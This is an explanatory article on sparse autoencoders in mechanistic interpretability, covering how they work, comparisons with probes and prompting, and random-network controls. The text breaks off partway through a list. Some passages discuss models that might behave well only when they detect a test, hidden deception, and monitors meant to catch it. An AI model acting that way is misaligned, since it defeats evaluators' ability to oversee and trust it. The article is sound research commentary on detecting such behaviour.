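# The public dispute over whether sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability work, and how policymakers would read it

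## What sparse autoencoders do and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. Engineers do not write those parts by hand; training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Engineers can read every one of those numbers without knowing why they produce the network's behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider a network understood if someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

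The best-known tool in mechanistic interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network that researchers train to rewrite another network's internal numbers in a form people can read. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers in the field, some of whom had built SAEs themselves, disagreed in public about whether the tool works and whether mechanistic interpretability as a whole can succeed. The dispute matters to policymakers because they may one day have to act on an alarming result drawn from a model's internals while knowing that experts disagree about the tools.

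### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In the simplest case, each number comes from one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its number is high. The whole list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these numbers, such as a curve in an image or Arabic script in a text.

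A neural network would be easy to read if each neuron stood for one feature, and some neurons come close. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons for curves and for dog heads in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They also found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate this neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the three had no subtle trait in common that explained the neuron's responses, though later work has reinterpreted it. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Olah and colleagues point out that if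 a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Tracing the network's reasoning from neuron to neuron then becomes impractical.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. Olah and colleagues saw something like it in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If each feature is a direction, and few features occur at the same time, a network can represent far more features than it has neurons, with only a little interference between them.

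Superposition is a theory about why neurons are polysemantic, though, and Bricken and colleagues themselves showed that neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, a network might have a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average prediction error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. The network therefore predicts better with a polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap.

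### From activations to a sparse code

If superposition holds, a model's interpretable units are directions in activation space, and researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find them. They run the model on a large body of text, record the activation vector **x** at one point in the network for each token, and train the SAE on those vectors in three steps.

The vector **x** goes in. An encoder then turns it into a much longer list **f**, the code, whose entries are

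$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Last, a decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions **d**ᵢ, plus a learned constant vector **c**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i$$

The directions form the dictionary, and each item in it, with its own fᵢ and **d**ᵢ, is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues note that "feature" has come to mean several different things. Using the word "latent" also leaves open whether the item matches anything in the model.

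Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the code's entries multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. This form of the penalty assumes that every **d**ᵢ has length one. Where lengths can vary, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each fᵢ by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the code entries tiny and the directions very long.

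A toy case shows the parts at work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and represents three things: cat as the direction (0.6, 0.8), car as (0.6, −0.8) and dog as (−1, 0). A picture of a cat at strength 5 gives **x** = (3, 4), and a car at strength 5 gives (3, −4). The first neuron reads 3 both times, so it is a cat-and-car neuron. Now let the SAE use those three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with all constants at zero. For the cat picture the encoder computes:

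- cat: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- car: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0
- dog: −1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = −3, which also becomes 0

The code is (5, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The code (6, 1, 1.2) also rebuilds (3, 4) perfectly, but it has entries for a cat, a car and a dog when only a cat is present. Its loss is 0.82. Without the penalty, both codes would have zero loss and training would not favor the readable one. But the penalty also makes the copy less accurate. At λ = 2, the best available cat entry drops from 5 to 4, because the loss is then 1 + 8 = 9 instead of 0 + 10 = 10, and the rebuilt vector shrinks to (2.4, 3.2). *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off at full scale, where a high penalty loses information and a low one gives codes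 that are harder to read. The scheme also works well only when few things are present at once. If a cat and a car appear together, **x** is (6, 0), the encoder gives each an entry of 3.6 instead of 5, and the copy comes out as (4.32, 0).

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, unlike in the toy case, where they were given in advance, and the loss does not check for them. It rewards reconstructing the model's activations accurately from a few directions at a time, and researchers hope these are also the directions the model uses.

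### Labels, probes and steering

Training produces directions that are numbered but not labeled. To label a latent, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. They can also compute which output words the latent's direction makes more likely. When there are millions of latents, a language model writes most of the labels. A common way to check a label is to test whether a model given only that label can predict when the latent will fire on new text.

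Bricken and colleagues gave one of the most careful demonstrations with a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. When they switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching latent. The latent did not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different latent fired instead. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked cases that were easy to analyse. For broader concepts, it is much harder to measure how often a latent fails to fire when it should, and Templeton and colleagues left that largely to future work. A latent's label is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is strongest when the latent fires strongly.

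Unlike an SAE, a linear probe starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher gathers labelled examples (say, honest and dishonest answers) and fits one set of weights that separates the two groups using the model's activations. Because probing is an old method that takes little computation, it is the natural baseline, the simpler method that an SAE must beat to show that it adds something. However, a probe needs a new labelled dataset for each concept and can only detect what somebody thought to label. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe picks up correlations, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property.

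Steering tests whether a model uses a latent. In a study of latents for social bias, Anthropic, the AI company behind both dictionary-learning papers, describes the method as adding a constant in the latent's direction to the model's internal state and watching how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering does not require an SAE, since the direction can also come from a probe or from subtracting one set of activations from another.

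### The hopes of 2023 and 2024

The two Anthropic papers set the expectations by which people later judged SAEs. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors recorded from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. In its announcement of the work, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023), Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science", and that it hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside.

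Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues reported training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The latents that did fire included some for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. A small comparison also favoured SAEs over directions built by subtracting a few negative examples from a few positive ones. Those directions could not be interpreted in any case tried, and they mostly failed at steering. They were a weak baseline, as Templeton and colleagues more or less acknowledged when they limited the result to cases with very few examples.

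In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic suggested that the method might help monitor systems for behaviour such as deceiving the user, and might serve as a "test set for safety" that finds problems remaining after visible behaviour looks fine. At the time, finding a full set of latents would have required far more computing power than training the model itself, and Templeton and colleagues stated that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety. Negative results from comparisons with simpler methods came later and made people more sceptical of the method.

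### Three different questions

When people ask whether interpretability "works", they may mean any of these:

1. Do SAE latents match concepts that the model itself uses?
2. Do SAEs beat simpler methods at practical jobs, such as detecting harmful requests?
3. Can mechanistic interpretability, as a programme, supply evidence about whether a model is safe?

Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than one might expect. An SAE could faithfully list the model's own concepts and still do worse than a probe, because the model may not have the concept a task requires. Sharkey and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why SAEs more often than not lack a small, clean set of latents for a useful concept. They also offer more mundane explanations, such as a dictionary that is too small or the wrong training text. For instance, SAEs trained on general text generally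 lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them.

A latent can also be useful even when it gives a false explanation of the model's behavior. It may track some property of the input closely enough to make an excellent detector, even though the model does nothing with it. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Developers can build a filter for harmful requests without settling that question, but anyone who wants to conclude that a model *intends* something has to settle it first.

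SAEs are one method within mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues also count probes as part of the field, so on their definition a probe that beats an SAE is one of the field's tools outperforming another. People who reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of how a network reaches its output will see the same result as a defeat for the field. Some of the public disagreement is over this definition. Even success with SAEs would not be enough to provide evidence of safety. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Human writing contains many examples of lying, so even a harmless model trained on it would probably have a latent for deception. Failing to find one is little reassurance when the SAE's dictionary is incomplete.

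Despite these gaps, people keep pursuing internal evidence because they fear that a model may behave well only when tested. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it detects a test, if the second model recognises every test. The two models' computations must still differ, since they would act differently once in use, and looking inside is the obvious way to search for the difference. Anthropic's interpretability team similarly describes its goal as finding problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

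A deception detector is hard to validate because researchers would normally test it on cases where they already know that the model is deceiving, and few such cases are available when a model hides its deception well. The detector then has to work on cases unlike the ones used to build it. Templeton and colleagues recognized this need and pointed to one hopeful sign, that latents learned from text alone also activated on matching images. But generalizing from text to images is very different from generalizing to a model that is hiding its deception.

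## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE's latents against, so from early 2025 several teams tested SAEs indirectly. They compared SAEs with simpler methods on downstream tasks, which are practical tasks that anyone can score without reference to interpretability. The simpler methods usually did better. How much this counts against SAEs depends on the task, the simpler method and who picked the test cases.

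### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran it after putting much of their effort into SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already let people do something new.

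They tested SAEs on a task where they expected them to have an edge, which was training a detector on one kind of data and using it on another. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning that it gives a weight to every number in the activation vector, so it can rely on any quirk that happens to separate harmful from harmless requests in the training data. A probe on a handful of latents, each tied to a recognisable concept, should have fewer quirks to rely on and should hold up better when the data change.

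The probes read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model from Google. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests from a safety benchmark with harmless instructions from a general dataset. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into answering requests it would normally refuse) to some harmful requests, and wrapped some alarming text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks that never appeared in training and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

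The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data, although the best of them came close to the dense probe in some cases. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The detailed results are slightly better than this summary suggests, since five latents already closed most of the gap. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse, that the sparse probe would handle unfamiliar data better than the dense one.

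The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a free set that DeepMind had trained on general text, so they may have underperformed because they lacked concepts specific to chat. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

Another test separated the SAE's own failings from those of a probe limited to a few latents. Smith and colleagues fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, so the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. Its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test data. Out of distribution, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. Starting from 0.999, a drop of 0.048 means going from about one wrongly ordered pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The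 SAEs discarded information that mattered mainly when the requests were unfamiliar.

It is less clear why the sparse probes did worse. The model may have no compact concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack some of the right directions, represent them badly, or represent the misleading quirks as well as the real signal. The first explanation would be a lasting problem, because harmful intent is the sort of concept people want to detect. Better training might fix the others. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

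SAEs did help to expose a flaw in the training data. When Smith and colleagues inspected the latents that best separated the two classes in an early version of the data, they found that one of the best fired on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, since every harmful example was an instruction, so a detector trained on those data could have scored well partly by detecting punctuation. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, so the dense probe benefited from the SAEs and might have done worse without them. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem by other means, given more time. The probing result, together with similar ones from other groups, led the team to deprioritise basic research on SAEs.

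A probe can outperform an SAE and still be too unreliable to depend on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, re-examined probes for malicious requests and found that they transferred poorly to new data. Simple methods that count short sequences of words performed comparably, and controlled experiments traced the probes' success to trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. DeepMind's test guarded against this to some extent, since a probe that detected only trigger words would have failed on the innocent tasks wrapped around alarming text. But the probe's near-perfect score in that test comes from one collection of datasets.

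### Probing on 113 datasets

SAEs might do better on tasks other than detecting harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball or whether one sentence logically followed from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

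For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those latents. They compared this with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

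Trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score overstates how good it is, because part of that score is luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by simulating a practitioner who picks one method per task using validation data, then scoring that method on separate test data. They ran the simulation once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. The difference in scores measures what SAEs add for someone who already has the baselines.

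With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went slightly *down*. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little there, because a dense probe learns easily from good data. They hoped for an advantage in four harder conditions:

- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples;
- class imbalance, with "yes" examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data;
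- label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped at random;
- covariate shift, where the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs, for instance because they are in another language (eight tasks).

SAEs brought no average improvement in any of the four settings, even though the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks in some of them. Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data would have been unreliable for choosing a probe, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse.

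One of the covariate-shift tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its automatic label, roughly "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this failure. Templeton and colleagues had found latents that carried over from text to images, so some latents generalise well, but evidently not all do. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model discard latents whose labels looked irrelevant to the task. On two tasks this raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the score had dropped, so the loss came mainly from relevant latents that failed to generalise, not from misleading ones.

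Several apparent advantages of SAEs shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues put as much effort into the baseline. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE-based classifiers slightly beat probes at detecting misuse related to biology. Their classifiers used each latent's highest value across the prompt, whereas most probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. They then built a baseline that learns how to weight tokens across the whole prompt, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

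Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression could also expose dataset faults that had seemed detectable only with an SAE. One SAE latent, which seemed to fire on ungrammatical English, often fired on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset lists as correct. Many of those sentences really were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, a latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A logistic regression classifier for the same task also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

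Some of the gains remained. The single latent was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression on sentences that the grammar dataset had mislabelled. An SAE also splits a pattern into parts that a researcher can inspect one by one, whereas a probe combines them into a single direction, so a quirk that is only the third most important part would be easy to miss. Ready-made tools for browsing latents also save time.

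The test design may have hurt the SAEs' results in two ways. All the tasks used layer 20. If a concept is poorly formed at that layer, a dense probe can still combine many weak traces of it, but a probe on a few latents has little information to use. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. To check whether newer SAEs do better, they compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

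### AxBench and the steering of models

In the best-known demonstration of an SAE, Anthropic steered a model into describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but did not compare this with simply asking the model to do so. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes such comparisons for 500 concepts at a time, on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts come from the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need them.

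The benchmark scores detection by AUROC. For steering, each method has to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

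A zero on any grade makes the overall score zero. In one case, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. The same model, steered towards China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended the sights of Beijing. It got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, and so 0 overall.

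The rivals included prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to bring up the concept, and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means is simpler still: it subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, trains one direction for detection and steering together. These are the averages over the two models and four layers:

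| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

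SAEs clearly lost, but their detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept. So the dictionaries usually did contain a decent detector, which the automatic labels had failed to identify. The 0.917 is not very impressive, though, because a classifier that merely counts words scored 0.914 on the same texts.

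Directions that were good for detection were not necessarily good for steering. The better-chosen latents steered no better than the original ones, and the linear probe, which had repeatedly beaten SAEs at detection, steered worse than they did. The claim that "simple baselines outperform SAEs" therefore holds only for some baselines on some tasks. In steering, prompting beat the SAE in 94.5% of comparisons, and difference in means did so in 58.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results at least partly to the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns.

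### Replies to AxBench

The first substantial reply kept AxBench's concepts and changed which latents to steer with. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointed out that labels usually come from the texts that make a latent fire, which reveals little about what the latent does to the output. One latent in their examples fires on the word "primary". Amplified strongly, it makes the model repeat "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent for hair, by contrast, produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues amplify a latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely the words associated with the latent become. They call the result the output score, and they discard latents that score low. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows:

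| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, strictest filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered average is close to LoRA's, but at layer 31 most of the improvement came before any filtering, when Arad and colleagues reran the original test and got 0.387 instead of 0.140. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable language-model judge might explain the difference. Either way, differences of a tenth or two between separate AxBench runs deserve little weight. The filtered average also covers only the latents that passed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Filtering does not help with concepts whose latents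 fail.

Later work makes the output-score filter look less dependable. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests another way of choosing latents on AxBench's 500 concepts at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model. Averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, the new method beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, so the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter on that model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the common practice, steering with the latents that correlate best with a behaviour, is not the best choice. The performance of SAE steering evidently depends a good deal on how latents are selected, and researchers have not settled on a method.

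In May 2026 came a reply whose title turns AxBench's around. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call it a partial rebuttal and claim that SAEs *can* outperform simple baselines. They changed more than Arad and colleagues had:

- **Labels.** In place of labels written by a language model, they used the tags that people attach to their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" or "alcohol". A latent received a tag if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others.
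- **Selection.** They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. AxBench had started from a sample of existing labels.
- **Layers and SAEs.** They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31, with sparser SAEs.
- **Strength.** They tried 20 steering strengths for each pair and picked the best by cross-validation. They present this as a departure from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept.

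With these changes, steering with latents from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher overall. Latents and prompts were nearly level on the concept grade, so most of the remaining gap was in fluency and following the instruction. This gap is consistent with Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

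Some of Jørgensen and Hansen's checks support the claim that selection made the difference. A random sample of latents with the old labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so a more lenient judge does not explain the improvement. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old labels. Steering also worked at layer 17, although they had done all their tuning on layer 32. Sparsity and the output score mattered little. However, they could not get SAE steering to work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

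The reply does overturn one conclusion that people drew from AxBench, that SAE directions have little effect on what a model writes. Many of them have a large effect, and AxBench's low scores were largely due to bad labels. The reply does not overturn AxBench's ranking of methods, since prompting, the simplest baseline, still scores highest. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts, not the new and simpler ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, so LoRA might have as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun it. Their procedure also favors SAEs, because it tests only concepts for which a well-matched latent exists. It needs thousands of tagged posts, which removes the main advantage of SAEs, that they need no labels. Someone with tagged posts about baseball could compute a difference in means from them directly, without an SAE.

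### What comparisons with baselines can and cannot show

These experiments suggest that if a company has labelled examples of what it wants to detect or produce, an SAE is usually not worth the considerable cost of training it. A linear probe is cheaper and at least as good for filtering harmful requests, and a prompt is better for making a model talk about baseball. Different teams, including some that had hoped for the opposite result, have found this pattern across more than a hundred tasks and several kinds of baseline.

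The same experiments are poor evidence that latents are meaningless. A detector can lose to a probe because the SAE drops information, because the latents are badly labelled, or because the model has no compact concept that matches the task. The 0.917 in AxBench and the successes of Jørgensen and Hansen show that bad labels alone can ruin a score. Prompting also wins at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions, which is unrelated to how well anyone understands the internals. Testing whether latents describe anything the model has learned requires a different kind of experiment, such as running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

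The comparisons also don't test SAEs on the task for which they seem best suited. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as making output more flattering or detecting whether a person is a basketball player. The more promising results come from tasks where the researcher needs to find the concept, such as learning which traits of a headline predict that people will click on it. A probe can't do this because it has to be trained on a concept the researcher has already chosen.

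Peng and colleagues add that a reconstruction cannot hold more information than the original activations, which puts an SAE at a disadvantage in any detection test. This is correct but does not fully explain the results. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that SAEs would tidy the existing information and so make it easier to learn from when examples were few or noisy, but they found that it was no easier.

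SAEs can also be tested fairly on discovery, provided they are compared with other methods that can propose concepts. Peng and colleagues cite a study led by their co-author Movva, in which an SAE was used to find traits that predict an outcome across a large set of texts. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or a language model prompted for hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a more mixed result on a task closer to safety work, finding how one AI model's answers differ from those of others. SAEs yielded valid hypotheses more often than language-model baselines when the comparison involved many models, but the two did about equally well in simpler comparisons. The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is thinner than the evidence against them as detectors, and some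 of it comes from advocates of the method.

Faulty latents also matter less in discovery. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines directly and check. It then no longer matters whether the latent fired on every protest. Once the question-mark latent at DeepMind had drawn attention to the problem, anyone could confirm it by looking at the data. An unattended monitor has no such second step, so its misses go uncorrected.

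Some researchers doubt that the usual comparisons test the right methods. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. An SAE's encoder has to compute its code in a single pass, which is why a cat and a car appearing together each got an entry of 3.6 instead of 5 in the previous section's toy case. Sparse coding, an older technique, searches for the best code for each input separately, and with the same three directions it would recover almost exactly 5 and 5. If the argument carries over to large models, SAEs' poor results so far would be due to the single-pass encoder, and the idea of sparse directions could still be right.

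All these comparisons depend on a good supply of labelled examples, and it is doubtful that one exists for hidden deception. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. But neither method has been shown to be better at detecting deception that nobody has been able to label.

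## Control tests of whether the explanations describe the model

Researchers use control tests to check whether a method's explanations describe the model at all. They remove or scramble what the method is supposed to explain, then rerun the analysis. If the new explanations are just as convincing, the original ones are not evidence about what the researchers removed or scrambled.

In a famous example from brain imaging, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to track the photographs. It tested thousands of spots separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

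*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem in a worse form. Its demonstration uses a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Yet when the network processed 300 film-review sentences, some of its activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual correction should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss as luck. A random network still passes on the words of the review in scrambled form, and a probe can learn to read sentiment from those, so its accuracy reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Findings about a trained network should therefore often be compared with results from a randomised network rather than with chance.

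### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the normal models and on several randomised versions. One version replaced every weight with random noise of matching size, another kept only the trained embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), and a third was the model before any training. They also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for each token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

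The researchers then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and scored how well the labels predicted where the latents fired. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. On the smallest models the trained version did better.

The likely reason is that many latents fire on a single token. A latent for the word "nature" can exist in a random network, since "nature" always enters as the same vector, and its label is very easy to check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models. The standard score did not capture this difference.

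Researchers who replied in public mostly made this point. In an online discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter noted that all three random-network latents shown in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. In another reply, a commenter blamed the evaluation methods and bet strongly that latents from random networks are much worse. Commenters also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had tried the control in 2023 on a one-layer model. Bricken's team also found many single-token latents and could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the narrower title about metrics.

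This control seriously weakens average label scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. It casts less doubt on a latent for something abstract, such as deception, that fires on many different wordings, because random networks seem to produce few of those. But Heap and colleagues did not test individual latents of that kind.

### SAEs with random parts

In February 2026 came a control that randomises the SAE and leaves the model alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

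- **Frozen Decoder.** Each latent gets a random direction that never changes. Only the encoder, which decides when latents fire, can learn.
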